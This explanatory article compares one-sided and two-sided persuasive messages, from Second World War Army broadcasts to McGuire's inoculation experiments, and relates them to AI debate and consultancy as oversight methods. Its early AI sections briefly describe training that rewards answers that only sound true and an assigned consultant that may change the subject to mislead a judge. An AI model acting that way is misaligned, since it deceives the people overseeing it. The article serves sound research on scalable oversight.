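# Two-sided and one-sided persuasive messages, and what they predict about AI debate

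## What one-sided messages, two-sided messages and AI debate are

A persuasive message is one-sided if it gives only the arguments for its conclusion, and two-sided if it also gives arguments against it. Researchers call this property sidedness. Since the 1940s, psychologists and communication scholars have run experiments to find out which kind of message changes more minds and which makes its source seem more believable. Much later, AI researchers took up a related question by comparing two ways of helping a person judge a claim. In debate, the person reads two AI systems arguing against each other, and in consultancy, the person hears from one AI advisor that argues for a single answer.

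### One claim in five forms

Take the claim that coffee counts towards the fluid a person needs each day. Many people have heard the opposite, because caffeine has a reputation for making the body pass more water. A leaflet in favour of coffee could simply leave that objection out:

> Coffee counts towards your daily fluid. A mug of black coffee is nearly all water, and four mugs come to 800 millilitres.

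That is a one-sided message. One source speaks, nobody answers, and the reader agrees or doesn't. If the author adds the objection and stops there, the leaflet becomes a nonrefutational two-sided message, one that mentions opposing arguments without answering them:

> Coffee counts towards your daily fluid. A mug of black coffee is nearly all water, and four mugs come to 800 millilitres. Admittedly, caffeine can make people pass more urine.

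A refutational two-sided message answers the opposing arguments it mentions:

> Coffee counts towards your daily fluid. A mug of black coffee is nearly all water, and four mugs come to 800 millilitres. Some people worry that caffeine makes them pass more urine, but regular coffee drinkers who had four mugs a day passed no more than they did on water.

The reply in the last version comes from an experiment reported in *No Evidence of Dehydration with Moderate Daily Coffee Intake* (Killer, Blannin and Jeukendrup, 2014). Fifty men who habitually drank coffee had four 200-millilitre mugs a day of either coffee or water. They produced about 2.4 litres of urine in 24 hours on either drink, and their total body water hardly differed.

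The word "two-sided" covers both of the longer leaflets, which is too coarse for some purposes. O'Keefe (2002), in *Persuasive Success And Normatively-Desirable Argumentative Conduct*, separates them because only a refutation defends the claim. An author who mentions an objection without answering it has, if anything, given readers a reason to disagree. The distinction also mattered when reviewers pooled the experiments. In all three leaflets, though, a single author writes everything, chooses any objection and how strongly to put it, and has the last word.

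In a debate, an opponent raises the objection instead of the author. One debater argues that coffee counts, the other argues that it does not, and each tries to convince a judge, the person or model that reads the arguments and picks an answer. The opponent might start with an experiment described by Killer and colleagues, in which six cups of coffee raised people's urine output by 41% over a day. The first debater can reply that those people had gone five days without caffeine beforehand, long enough to lose their tolerance to it. The opponent might then argue only about very large doses. Antonio, Newmire and colleagues (2024), in *Common questions and misconceptions about caffeine supplementation*, accept that 500 milligrams or more may increase urine output. The first debater can answer that the four mugs in the 2014 experiment held about 300 milligrams. In many versions the judge can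 question either side during the debate, and at the end the judge answers yes or no.

Consultancy keeps the judge but removes one of the debaters. The remaining one, the consultant, argues for an answer the experimenters assign, usually so that it is right half the time. Suppose the consultant has to argue that coffee does not count. It cites the 41% increase and adds that some people recommend a glass of water with every cup of coffee. Both statements are true. The judge may ask whether the figure holds for someone who drinks coffee every day, but only the consultant can answer, and because it has to argue "no", it may change the subject. In a debate, an opponent would have had a strong reason to bring up the five days without caffeine.

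Other researchers proposed debate in 2018, and Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) introduced consultancy as a baseline for it in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. In their version, the debaters write opening statements without seeing each other's and then take turns. After each round, the judge states how probable each answer looks and chooses whether to continue, with each further round slightly lowering the judge's score. The consultant gets twice the space per turn, so a round of consultancy has room for as much argument as a round of debate. Other teams change these details. For example, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, fix the length at three rounds and have judges record a verdict and a confidence rating before and after them.

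Michael and colleagues made the consultant wrong half the time partly to keep the comparison with debate even. One of two debaters always defends the wrong answer, so a debate judge starts from even odds, and a consultancy judge should too. They also wanted a worst case of a common way of training AI models, in which people rate a model's answers and the model learns to produce whatever earns high ratings. If the raters cannot tell a true answer from one that merely sounds true, the training rewards sounding true. Michael and colleagues grant that a model trained this way may be right more than half the time. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton and colleagues, 2024) therefore also studies open consultancy, in which the advisor picks its own answer, which is closer to ordinary use of a chatbot. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that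 a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is already in much the same position as a consultancy judge.

*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) describes another variant, double consultancy, in which the judge reads two consultants' cases together, one for each answer, but neither consultant replies to the other. Comparing double consultancy with debate therefore gives an estimate of what the replies contribute, which bears directly on the difference between mentioning an objection and answering it.

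### Attitude change, accuracy and credibility

The two fields are worth reading together because both study how hearing the other side affects a listener. The reader of the one-sided leaflet and the judge in a consultancy each get one case from one source, while the reader of the refutational leaflet and the judge of a debate both see an objection and a reply to it. But the two fields measure success differently, which causes most of the difficulty in applying findings from one to the other.

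Persuasion researchers measure how far people's attitudes move towards the speaker's conclusion. They might ask readers of two leaflets to rate, from 1 to 7, how far they agree that coffee counts towards daily fluid, and then compare the two averages. By this measure, the better leaflet is the one whose readers end up closer to the author's conclusion, whether or not that conclusion is right.

Experiments on AI debate measure accuracy, the share of judgments that are correct, so they need questions with known answers. Michael and colleagues used questions about short stories that only the debaters could read. Rahman and colleagues used claims about COVID-19 that experts had already checked against scientific articles.

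A little arithmetic shows how far apart the two measures can drift. Let *a* be the share of judges who end up agreeing with the consultant when the consultant is right, and *b* the share who agree when the consultant is wrong. With each case making up half the sessions,

$$\text{accuracy} = \tfrac{1}{2}a + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-b) = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}(a-b)$$

The consultant's success at persuasion is the average of *a* and *b*, while judges' accuracy depends only on the gap between them. A consultant who persuades 90% of judges when right and 70% when wrong persuades 80% overall, and the judges are 60% accurate. A less persuasive consultant, with rates of 70% and 30%, persuades only half of the judges, but they are 70% accurate. If judges believe the consultant equally often whether the consultant is right or wrong, accuracy stays at 50%, however eloquent the consultant is. A debate has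 no single speaker whose conclusion judges can move towards, so attitude change in the older sense has no obvious direction.

Many persuasion experiments also measure credibility, which is a judgment about the source and can change independently of agreement with the claim. *The Effect of Top-Level Domains and Advertisements on Health Web Site Credibility* divides it into expertise, the communicator's ability to know the truth about a topic, and trustworthiness, which concerns the motive to tell it. The same paper gives commercial gain as an example of a motive to bias information. If a coffee trade association printed the leaflet, readers might accept that it knows a lot about coffee but doubt that it would publish anything unfavorable. Credibility here always means perceived credibility. Researchers ask the audience to rate the source, so a dishonest source can score well. *Perceived truth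 of statements and simulated social media postings* notes that researchers often treat credibility as one dimension instead of separating the two parts.

### Effect sizes, averages and intervals

Reviewers convert each experiment's result into an effect size so that they can compare experiments that used different topics and rating scales. In this field the effect size is usually *r*, a correlation that expresses the difference between two message forms. Zero means that the two forms did equally well. Here a positive value means that the two-sided form did better, and a negative value means that the one-sided form did better.

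An *r* of .08 is easier to judge as percentages. Rosenthal and Rubin's *A Simple, General Purpose Display of Magnitude of Experimental Effect* (1982) proposed a conversion that adds half of *r* to 50% for one group and subtracts half of *r* from 50% for the other. If 100 people read the two-sided leaflet and 100 read the one-sided leaflet, an *r* of .08 means that roughly 54 of the first group and 46 of the second score above the median of all 200 attitude scores. Randolph and Edmondson's *Using the Binomial Effect Size Display (BESD)* (2005) stresses that these are standardised percentages, which assume equal groups and an overall success rate of 50%. Critics complain that lay readers take them for raw data. The conversion also slightly overstates the difference if attitudes follow a bell curve, in which case the split is nearer 53 to 47.

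The other common effect size, *d*, is the gap between two averages in standard deviations, a measure of how widely individual scores spread. When the two groups are the same size, *r* = *d*/√(*d*² + 4), so an *r* of .08 corresponds to a *d* of about 0.16. On an IQ scale with a standard deviation of 15, that is a gap of 2.4 points.

Both numbers measure a difference between messages. O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021), in *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*, warn that a small effect size doesn't mean persuasion failed. If both leaflets convince nearly everyone, *r* will be close to zero.

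A meta-analysis averages the effect sizes from many experiments, normally giving larger experiments more weight. The simplest method weights each study by its number of participants. If one study of 300 people finds an *r* of .12 and another of 100 people finds −.04, the plain average is .04, but the sample-weighted average is (300 × .12 − 100 × .04) / 400, which is .08.

An average like this can hide differences between studies, such as which leaflet worked better in the invented examples above. Some differences arise by chance, since every experiment samples a limited number of people, but others may be real. Reviewers call real variation in effects between studies heterogeneity. They can try to explain it by looking for a moderator, a condition that changes the size or direction of an effect. In the coffee example, prior knowledge could be a moderator. Readers who already know about caffeine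 and urine might find the one-sided leaflet evasive, while readers who had never heard the objection might first learn of it from the two-sided one. If the first group gave an *r* of .10 and the second, equally large, an *r* of −.10, the average would be zero even though the choice of leaflet mattered in both groups.

Two different ranges go with a pooled average, and people often confuse them. A 95% confidence interval gives the range in which the average effect probably lies. A 95% prediction interval gives the range in which the effect found by the next similar study probably lies. Siemens, Borenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond prediction intervals in meta-analysis*, calculate the second as

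$$\text{average} \pm t\sqrt{\tau^2 + SE^2}$$

where *SE* is the uncertainty about the average, τ (tau) is the standard deviation of the true effects across studies, and *t* is a multiplier close to 2 when there are many studies. The confidence interval leaves τ out of this last step. Its width depends on *SE*, which shrinks as studies pile up, whereas τ does not shrink if the effects really differ.

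Suppose that 40 studies of leaflets give an average *r* of .08, with an *SE* of .02 and a τ of .10. The confidence interval runs from .04 to .12, so we can be fairly certain that the two-sided form is better on average. The prediction interval runs from about −.13 to .29, so the one-sided version of a particular leaflet could still do better. Siemens and colleagues give a real example from 16 studies of a way of organising midwife care. The risk of a caesarean fell by 9% on average, and the confidence interval excluded the possibility of no effect, but the prediction interval ran from a 26% reduction to a 12% increase. Prediction intervals need a reasonable number of studies, so O'Keefe and Hoeken left out any meta-analysis with fewer than ten effect sizes.

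## The first experiments, 1945 to 1953

In early 1945 the US Army had a morale problem, because too many of its soldiers thought the war was nearly over. A directive called for programmes to show them how much fighting remained. The people who made the Army's orientation material had often argued about whether to include opposing arguments. Some wanted to give only the reasons for their conclusion, because mentioning the opposite case might raise doubts in men who had none. Others thought that soldiers had a right to hear both sides, and suspected that a man who disagreed would spend a one-sided broadcast rehearsing his own arguments, annoyed that nobody had mentioned them.

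Carl Hovland, Arthur Lumsdaine and Fred Sheffield, who worked for the War Department's Research Branch, ran an experiment on one-sided and two-sided messages. They published it in *Experiments on Mass Communication* (1949), and Schramm (1954) reprinted the chapter in *The Process and Effects of Mass Communication*. Much of what textbooks later taught about the subject comes from this experiment.

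### Two broadcasts about the war with Japan

The Army recorded two radio programmes in which a commentator analysed the Pacific war and concluded that it would last at least two years after V-E Day (victory in Europe). The one-sided programme ran for about 15 minutes. It covered the distances and supply problems in the Pacific, Japan's stockpiles, the determination of the Japanese people, and the main part of the Japanese army, which American troops had not yet met. The two-sided programme contained all of this in the same form, plus four minutes on American advantages and Japanese weaknesses. These included American naval superiority, Japan's shipping losses and weaker industry, and the chance to turn all American forces on Japan once Germany had fallen.

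The two-sided programme mentioned these objections more than it answered them. As Hovland and colleagues describe it, the commentator in effect argued that the job would be difficult even allowing for them. This weighed the objections against the main case without rebutting each one, so the programme was closer to a nonrefutational message than a refutational one. It also spent much less time on the case for a short war and did not try to make that case as strongly as possible. Cohen (1964), in *The Communication*, a textbook chapter on this research, pointed out that later work would have to examine how far a message explicitly refutes the arguments it raises.

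In the first week of April 1945, soldiers in eight training companies filled in what they took for a general War Department survey. Among many other things, it asked how long they thought the war with Japan would last after V-E Day. The following week, during the weekly orientation hour, one randomly chosen platoon from each company heard the one-sided programme and another heard the two-sided programme. A third platoon from each company, the control group, heard neither. Everyone then filled in another questionnaire, which the researchers passed off as a request for opinions on the programme or, in the control group, on orientation meetings in general. Both forms were unsigned, so the researchers matched each man's two forms by his date of birth, schooling and similar details. Many men missed one of the two sessions, which left 214 in each programme group and 197 in the control group.

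The researchers counted a change of opinion if a man's estimate moved by at least half a year. For each group, they subtracted the share of men who shortened their estimates from the share who lengthened them. They then subtracted the control group's figure, since news from the Pacific was changing some minds anyway. If 55% of a group lengthened their estimates, 10% shortened them, and the control group had a net change of 5%, the programme's net effect would be 40%.

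Both programmes changed the men's opinions by about the same amount. The share who expected the war to last more than a year and a half rose from 37% to 59% after the one-sided programme and from 38% to 59% after the two-sided one, while it fell from 36% to 34% in the control group (Severin and Tankard, 1979, *Communications Theories*).

The commentator was wrong. Most military experts at the time thought the evidence pointed to a long war, but Japan announced its surrender on 15 August 1945, just over three months after Germany surrendered on 8 May. The men who lengthened their estimates therefore moved further from the truth, yet they all counted as successes because the experiment measured attitude change, not accuracy.

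### One small group of men

The two programmes were equally effective on average, but which one worked better depended on what the men had believed beforehand. About three in four had expected the war to last less than two years, and so disagreed with the commentator. Among them, the one-sided programme had a net effect of 36% and the two-sided programme 48%. Among the men who already expected at least two years of war, the net effects were 52% for the one-sided programme and 23% for the two-sided one.

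Which programme had the larger effect also depended on schooling. Among men who had not graduated from high school, the net effect was 46% for the one-sided programme and 31% for the two-sided one. Among graduates, it was 35% for the one-sided programme and 49% for the two-sided one.

Textbooks turned these two comparisons into a rule. A speaker should give one side to people who already agree and to the less educated, and both sides to people who disagree and to the better educated. Severin and Tankard present it this way, as two separate findings. But the rule gives contradictory advice about a graduate who already agrees, and also about a nongraduate who disagrees. Hovland and colleagues had looked at these combinations too:

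| Schooling | Initial estimate | One-sided programme | Two-sided programme | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not a high school graduate | Under two years (disagreed) | 44% | 51% | +7 |
| Not a high school graduate | Two years or more (agreed) | 64% | −3% | −67 |
| High school graduate | Under two years (disagreed) | 30% | 44% | +14 |
| High school graduate | Two years or more (agreed) | 39% | 54% | +15 |

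The two-sided programme did better in three of the four groups, including both groups for which the two parts of the rule conflict. Among graduates, initial opinion made almost no difference to which programme worked better. The one-sided programme did better only among nongraduates who already agreed, and this group lowered the two-sided programme's average advantage both for nongraduates and for men who already agreed. If a quarter of the nongraduates agreed at the start, as in the sample as a whole, the average advantage for nongraduates should be about ¾ × 7 − ¼ × 67, or −12 points. The reported figure was −15. Similarly, if half of the men who already agreed were graduates, the average for that group should be (15 − 67)/2, or −26, against a reported −29. The recommendations to use one-sided messages for nongraduates and for people who already agree therefore rest largely on the same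 result.

Some early accounts were more precise than the rule. When the Social Science Research Council announced the book in June 1949, it reported that the two-sided version was superior for men of greater intellectual ability "regardless of initial position". Cohen also gives the combined result. Vinson's master's thesis, *Resistance to Persuasion* (1978), describes one-sided messages as superior only for an uneducated audience that already agrees, which is what the table shows.

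### How much the experiment can support

The rule is based on a very small group. The numbers that Hovland and colleagues give for the men who disagreed imply that roughly 60 men in each programme group agreed at the start. If half of them were nongraduates, about 30 nongraduates who already agreed heard each programme. The researchers warned that results for such small groups were unstable, though they put the probability of a gap as large as 67 points arising by chance at less than one in 100. But they compared the programmes in four groups, so the chance of finding a gap that large in at least one of them was higher. Their calculation also seems to treat the men as independent, although they listened in only eight platoons per programme, and men in the same platoon may have shared opinions or reacted to each other. The effect may well be real for these soldiers and these recordings, but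 advice about audiences in general needs evidence from more than about 60 trainees.

The better-known gap among men who disagreed, 48% against 36%, is also uncertain. With about 150 men in each group, the 95% confidence interval for the gap would run from about 1 to 23 points if the net effects were simple percentages. Net effects are noisier because men can move in either direction, so the true interval is wider and may well include zero.

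The measure works better for men who initially disagreed with the commentator than for those who already agreed. The commentator concluded that the war would take *at least* two years. A man who had expected four years and now said two still agreed, but he counted against the programme. A man who said three years both times counted as unaffected. Some of the apparent damage among men who already agreed could therefore reflect a move from a very long estimate to a moderately long one. American advantages would be a sensible reason for such a move. Hovland and colleagues suggested another explanation, that the strong points on the other side were new to some of these men.

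The experiment also used only one topic and one pair of recordings. Even if the difference between the two programmes were certain, it could come from these particular objections, the way the writers fitted them in, or the four extra minutes of listening. A different pair on another subject might give a different result. The researchers considered repeating the experiment at another camp but decided against it because the situation in the Pacific was changing too fast. Reviewers could test the rule statistically only decades later, once other experimenters had covered many more topics.

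The researchers found a flaw in the two-sided programme. Neither recording mentioned the Soviet Union, because the Army could take no position on whether the Soviets would join the war against Japan. Soviet help was an obvious reason to expect a shorter war, especially since the men heard the programmes less than a week after Moscow announced that it would not renew its nonaggression pact with Japan. When the second questionnaire asked what important topics were missing, 23% of the men who had heard the two-sided programme wrote in Russian help, compared with 13% of those who had heard the one-sided programme.

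The omission seems to have hurt the two-sided programme's credibility. Hovland and colleagues had reason to expect that men would find it more complete and impartial, but only 42% said that it took all the important facts into account, against 48% for the one-sided programme. The gap was much wider among men who expected a short war and a great deal of Russian help, at 28% against 46%. Men who expected a short war without much Russian help rated the two programmes about the same. In a trial in March, when Russian help was less prominent in the news, 347 infantrymen had judged the two-sided programme more complete.

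Hovland and colleagues concluded that a speaker who appears to cover both sides has to include every important objection the audience knows, or the message may "boomerang". They argued that people accept an openly one-sided case for what it is but hold a seemingly complete one to a higher standard. The ratings fit this account fairly well, but the evidence that the omission also made the programme less persuasive is much weaker. Among men who expected a short war, the two-sided programme's advantage was 7 points for those counting on Russia and 16 points for the rest. With 66 to 86 men in each group, that 9-point difference could easily be chance.

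For political reasons, the Army's writers left out one of the best arguments for a short war, that the Soviet Union might join the fight against Japan. An opponent in a debate would have had a strong incentive to raise it. The Soviet Union did declare war on Japan, on 8 August 1945.

### Resistance to a later opponent

The soldiers answered right after the broadcast, before anyone could dispute what the commentator said. Lumsdaine and Irving Janis, another psychologist from the wartime group, later studied what happens when someone does dispute the message. Their paper came out in 1953, and Severin and Tankard describe its design and results.

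The new topic was how soon the Soviet Union could produce atomic bombs in large numbers. Two recorded radio programmes argued that it would take at least five years. The one-sided version said that the Russians lacked some crucial secrets, effective espionage and enough industry. The two-sided version also briefly mentioned uranium mines in Siberia, the country's many top scientists and the growth of its industry since the war. A week later, half of each group heard a second programme, in which a different speaker argued that the Soviet Union had probably already developed the bomb. According to Cohen, this speaker elaborated on the objections from the two-sided programme and added some new material.

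Among listeners who heard only the first speaker, the two versions again did about equally well. The net share who moved towards the speaker's conclusion was 64% for the one-sided version and 69% for the two-sided one. Among those who also heard the second speaker, the net share was 2% for the one-sided version and 61% for the two-sided one. Severin and Tankard do not give the group sizes needed to calculate a margin of error, but this 59-point gap is far larger than any difference in the Army's overall comparison.

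The two-sided version had little advantage in changing opinions but a very large one in keeping them changed. Lumsdaine and Janis described its listeners as "inoculated", a comparison with vaccination that William McGuire later developed into a theory. Briefly mentioning the objections was enough to produce the effect, even though, by this description, the two-sided version didn't answer them in detail. One possible reason is that listeners had already heard some of the second speaker's points from someone who concluded the opposite, so the points seemed less new. Leon Festinger, whom Cohen cites, proposed instead that the two-sided programme may have started more conversations during the week before the second broadcast, and that people give up an opinion less easily when their friends share it.

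People who heard the one-sided version and then the second speaker were somewhat like a judge in double consultancy, and their opinions as a group ended up almost where they had started. By Lumsdaine and Janis's measure, this is a lack of resistance, but for a judge trying to get the right answer, giving up an opinion after hearing the other side may be the correct response to the evidence.

Cohen reports that Hovland, Janis and Harold Kelley, in their own summary of the two experiments, changed the rule to account for later opposition. They recommended a two-sided message for any audience that disagreed at the start or would later hear the other side. One-sided messages were better only for people who already agreed and would hear no opposition. This version left out schooling, and it was taught for a long time. *Communication for Managers*, a set of slides from the Massachusetts Institute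 of Technology, includes a decision chart based first on the audience's bias and then on whether to expect opposition.

### An early experiment with a debate

In the same year, *Propaganda, Debate, and Impartial Presentation as Determiners of Attitude Change* (Jarrett and Sherriffs, 1953) compared a debate with other ways of presenting two sides. (Some indexes credit the study to William Allen, who wrote an abstract of it.) The experiment used 815 students at the University of California, and its topic was the relative value of men and women in American culture. One group read a strong argument in favour of men, and another read a strong argument in favour of women. A third read a debate that presented the two cases as opposing sides of a controversy. A fourth read an impartial account of both cases by a single author. A control group read an essay on an unrelated subject. The students took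 a disguised attitude test on a Friday, did the reading the following Monday and then took the test again.

As Jarrett and Sherriffs expected, the one-sided arguments moved readers in the direction of the argument. They also expected the impartial presentation to make readers more moderate, and the debate to push them further towards what they already believed. Both predictions held for the men. The women's results were hard to interpret because the women, to the researchers' surprise, had also started out favouring men. The researchers thought a debate would push people further the more emotionally involved they were, but they had no satisfactory way to measure involvement. Allen's abstract gives no effect sizes, and quotes the researchers' caution that not every result was statistically significant.

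This evidence is slight, but it is discouraging for anyone who hopes that debate will correct mistaken opinions. The men seem to have become more moderate when one impartial author presented the two positions, and more partisan when they read the same positions as a debate. But their reaction to the debate has at least one other possible explanation. They probably favoured men to begin with, and if so, a debate in which the case for men was simply stronger would have moved them the same way. To tell these explanations apart, the researchers would have needed readers who started out on the other side.

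## Why answering objections might persuade, as explained from the 1960s to the 1980s

The experiments of 1945 to 1953 did not show why hearing an objection would make someone more likely to accept a conclusion. Over the next three decades, psychologists developed several explanations. These explanations differ on which audiences need to hear objections and on what happens when an author raises an objection without answering it.

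### Inoculation

William McGuire started with beliefs that almost nobody disputes. Some American prisoners in the Korean War had struggled to defend democratic values against their captors' arguments. *Playing with Fire* (Stanchi, 2008), a review written for lawyers, recounts one proposed reason, which was that nobody had challenged those values at home. McGuire argued more generally that people avoid arguments against their beliefs, so they become confident in them without practice defending them. He thought giving people more arguments in favour did little good, because those arguments seemed to repeat the obvious.

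A weakened objection with an answer attached should work better because it makes the objection less plausible when people meet it again in a stronger form. It also makes them realise that someone could attack their belief, which motivates them to look for support. McGuire took the comparison with vaccination from Lumsdaine and Janis, and likened people with unchallenged beliefs to someone who grew up in a germ-free environment.

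McGuire, in *The Effectiveness of Supportive and Refutational Defenses in Immunizing and Restoring Beliefs* (1961), tested the theory on 168 psychology students at the University of Illinois. The topics were four health beliefs that students took for granted, such as that everyone should brush their teeth after every meal if possible. The students thought they were taking a test of analytic ability, in which they read essays of about 600 words and underlined the crucial clause in each paragraph. A supportive essay gave two arguments for the belief. A refutational essay named two objections and answered them in detail, but gave no arguments for the belief. An attacking essay developed two objections at full strength, either the same two or two new ones. At the end, the students rated how far they agreed with each belief on a 15-point scale. These are the averages when any defence came before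 the attack:

| Defence | No attack | Attack using the objections already answered | Attack using new objections |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.44 | – | 9.94 |
| Supportive essay | 13.48 | – | 10.54 |
| Refutational essay | 11.30 | 12.16 | 9.96 |
| Both essays | 12.62 | 11.51 | 11.25 |

The supportive essay, a one-sided message, produced the strongest belief as long as nobody attacked that belief. After an attack, students who had read only this essay were hardly better off than students with no defence at all. The refutational essay protected its readers well against the objections it had answered but not at all against new ones. Reading both essays, the closest match to a refutational two-sided message, gave fairly good protection against either attack. As in Lumsdaine and Janis's experiment, the benefit of answering objections appeared only after an attack.

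Students who read both essays read twice as much as the others, which could account for some of their advantage over the supportive group. Some of the averages come from only 24 students. That may be why the refutational group scored lower without an attack than after one. No essay mentioned objections without answering them, so the experiment provides no evidence about nonrefutational messages.

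The failure against new objections surprised McGuire, who had found good protection in two earlier studies. Those studies had left two days or a week between the defence and the attack, whereas here one essay came straight after the other. McGuire suggested that people need time to find their own supporting arguments. That explanation came after the result, but later field research fits it reasonably well. Stanchi describes a study of the 1986 Senate race in South Dakota, in which voters who had received an inoculating message were less affected by attack advertisements, even ones about a different issue. The protection weakened over the following three weeks.

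In *Sixty Years Later*, Fransen, Mollen and colleagues (2023) repeated the first inoculation experiment, which McGuire and Demetrios Papageorgis had published in 1961. They recruited 679 students in the Netherlands and waited two to seven days between the defence and the attack. Belief then fell by 1.40 points among students who had read a refutation, 2.40 among those who had read supporting arguments, and 2.22 among those who had read neither. But these falls are measured from after the defence, when the supportive group's average was already 0.47 points above the refutational group's. After the attack, the supportive group averaged 10.97 and the refutational group 11.51. So only about half of the one-point difference between their falls reflects stronger belief at the end, and the rest reflects the supportive group losing a gain it had just made.

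Inoculation theory is mainly about friendly audiences. It predicts that a refutational message will protect their belief better than a one-sided message, but not that it will strengthen the belief more at first. It predicts little about a hostile audience, which does not yet hold the belief to be protected. McGuire also doubted that the results would apply to controversial subjects. People who know that their view has critics don't need an essay to alert them to this. They might welcome supporting arguments while avoiding reminders of the opposition.

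As in the Army study, success did not depend on whether the belief was true. One of McGuire's four truisms was that everyone should get a yearly chest X-ray to detect tuberculosis, which doctors no longer recommend.

### Credibility and discounting

A second explanation, which researchers call the discounting hypothesis, concerns readers' trust in the author. Readers who already know the objection to coffee may decide that the one-sided leaflet's author doesn't know about it or is hiding it. Either way, they have less reason to trust the rest of the leaflet.

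In *Argumentative Message Structure and Prior Familiarity as Predictors of Source Credibility*, a 1967 doctoral thesis at Michigan State University, Weston described two opposing effects of mentioning an objection. It gives the audience a reason to reject the claim, which should reduce persuasion, but it should also make the author look fairer and better informed, which should increase persuasion. The gain should be larger if the audience already knows the objection, because it learns nothing damaging, and the loss should be larger if the objection is new. Two-sided messages should therefore work best on well-informed audiences and on hostile ones, who usually know some objections. A friendly audience that has never heard the objection won't fault the author for leaving it out.

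The hypothesis is less clear about nonrefutational messages. People may credit an author for conceding a point against their own interest, or they may assume that a real expert would have had an answer. Stanchi describes a similar disagreement among trial lawyers about whether to volunteer damaging facts. Many believe that jurors forgive a weakness that a lawyer admits but not one that a lawyer seems to have hidden. Supporters of "sponsorship theory" disagree, arguing that jurors expect a lawyer to present the best possible case and so infer that any damaging fact in it must be important.

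In one of Stanchi's examples, a plaintiff suing for employment discrimination was fired from a previous job. On the sponsorship view, the plaintiff's lawyer should not bring up the firing, even if the other side probably will, and should later tell the jury that it is irrelevant. Both camps rely on professional judgment about jurors. To test their disagreement, an experiment would have to measure the author's credibility as well as agreement, because both should rise if discounting explains the advantage of two-sided messages.

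### The elaboration likelihood model

By the late 1970s there were many theories of persuasion, and findings often conflicted. Richard Petty and John Cacioppo argued that most of these theories described one of two processes. In the central route, people think carefully about the arguments, while in the peripheral route they rely on something simpler, such as whether the source is an expert. Petty and Cacioppo called careful thinking about a message "elaboration". In their elaboration likelihood model, people elaborate when they have both the motivation and the ability.

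Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman (1981), in *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion*, tested the model by asking undergraduates to consider a compulsory exam for final-year students, which they opposed. The arguments for it were strong or weak, and came from a source with high or low expertise. Some students heard that the exam might begin soon enough to affect them, and others that it was years away. The quality of the arguments made more difference than the source when the issue was personally relevant, and less when it was not. In *Central and Peripheral Routes* (1983), Petty, Cacioppo and Schumann found a similar pattern in advertising, where a product's endorser mattered more to people who were less involved.

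Neither experiment compared one-sided with two-sided messages, so the model's predictions about sidedness have to be inferred. People who disagree with a message and know the subject are likely to think of objections as they read. A refutational message answers those objections, a one-sided message leaves them unanswered, and a nonrefutational message may add to them. People who already agree have less reason to look for faults, so the choice of message should matter less to them. If an objection raised in the message does prompt them to think, the result should depend on how good the answer is. The model therefore implies that audience favourability and knowledge of the subject are both important moderators.

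But the model can also fit other results. A friendly reader who isn't thinking hard might take the presence of an objection as a sign of fairness, so a nonrefutational message would do well. According to Stanchi, some researchers have proposed that two-sided messages make people think more because the messages seem balanced and well informed. That would help an author with strong arguments and hurt one with weak arguments. Unless experimenters also measure how much people think and what they think, they could make the model fit almost any difference in how well two messages persuade.

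### Experiments that pointed in different directions

Weston reviewed the experiments on sidedness, from the Army study to Godwin Chu's work in 1966, and found the results "inconclusive and often contradictory". Some favoured one-sided messages, some favoured two-sided ones, and some showed no difference. Weston blamed the category itself, because a "two-sided" message could contain any amount of opposing material and experimenters rarely checked whether the audience had heard it before. Chester Insko did check, and found in 1962 that prior familiarity with an issue made both kinds of message less persuasive, but weakened the one-sided kind more.

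Weston's own experiment controlled what people knew about the US civil defence programme for nuclear war. The participants were 240 business students at Michigan State. At a first session, each student read arguments about two of three issues: fallout, firestorms, and recovery after an attack. Half read arguments for the programme and half read arguments against it. A week later, each read a one-sided or refutational message that took the opposite position. This message covered one of the two familiar issues, both, or all three. Weston measured how far attitudes moved towards the message's conclusion, on a scale from −6 to +6.

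When the message covered only the two familiar issues, the refutational version moved attitudes by 1.01 points and the one-sided version by 0.64. With only one familiar issue, the figures were 0.59 and 0.14. Adding the unfamiliar issue to the two familiar ones cut the refutational version's effect to 0.46, even though the message answered the new objection too. The one-sided version's effect barely changed, at 0.62. As Weston had predicted, answering objections helped only when the students already knew them.

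The results gave less support to Weston's explanation for the prediction. Weston had expected the refutational message to persuade by making its author more credible, but on a seven-point scale the students rated the author's trustworthiness at 4.78 after the refutational messages and 4.81 after the one-sided ones. They rated expertise at 5.15 and 4.91, a difference that was not statistically significant. Weston wondered whether the rating scales were too crude. Researchers had developed them using famous people such as John F. Kennedy and Fidel Castro, and they included pairs like "kind–cruel" that hardly apply to an anonymous author. The questionnaire also omitted two of the four expertise scales by mistake.

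The thesis reports enough to estimate 95% confidence intervals for both differences. The interval for expertise runs from about −0.05 to 0.53 points, so a moderate benefit is still possible. The interval for trustworthiness runs from about −0.26 to 0.21, so any benefit is likely small. The trustworthiness result counts against the idea that the students saw the one-sided author as dishonest, at least when the author was unknown and the students had formed their opinions on the subject a week earlier.

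Familiarity was also decisive in three experiments by Hass and Linder (1972), in *Counterargument availability and the effects of message structure on persuasion*. In the first, 84 students knew in advance that someone would try to persuade them. Hass and Linder expected a message that acknowledged objections early to do better with these students, but it did significantly worse. They got the same result in a second experiment, with 134 students, and traced it to the passage about the objections. They had meant the passage to acknowledge the objections, but it actually refuted them inadequately. They concluded that a poor answer to an objection can strengthen people's resistance, whereas a full answer or a simple acknowledgement may reduce it.

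The third experiment used 150 students and an issue that was new to them. Hass and Linder gave some of them objections beforehand. For these students, a message that acknowledged the objections at the start persuaded more than one that acknowledged them at the end or left them out. For the rest, the order was reversed, and leaving out the objections worked best. Hass and Linder thought the results depended on how much people argue back. Someone with an objection in mind may keep returning to it until the speaker brings it up, much as the Army's writers had suspected. This explanation does not require any change in the author's credibility.

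Weston agrees with Hass and Linder that raising an unfamiliar objection is a mistake, but they looked for agreement after the message. McGuire, whose students had probably never heard a case against brushing their teeth, looked for it after an opponent had attacked, so the findings need not conflict. Even in McGuire's results, the students who read only supporting arguments had the highest average agreement before any attack. An unfamiliar objection may reduce agreement at first but preserve more of it later.

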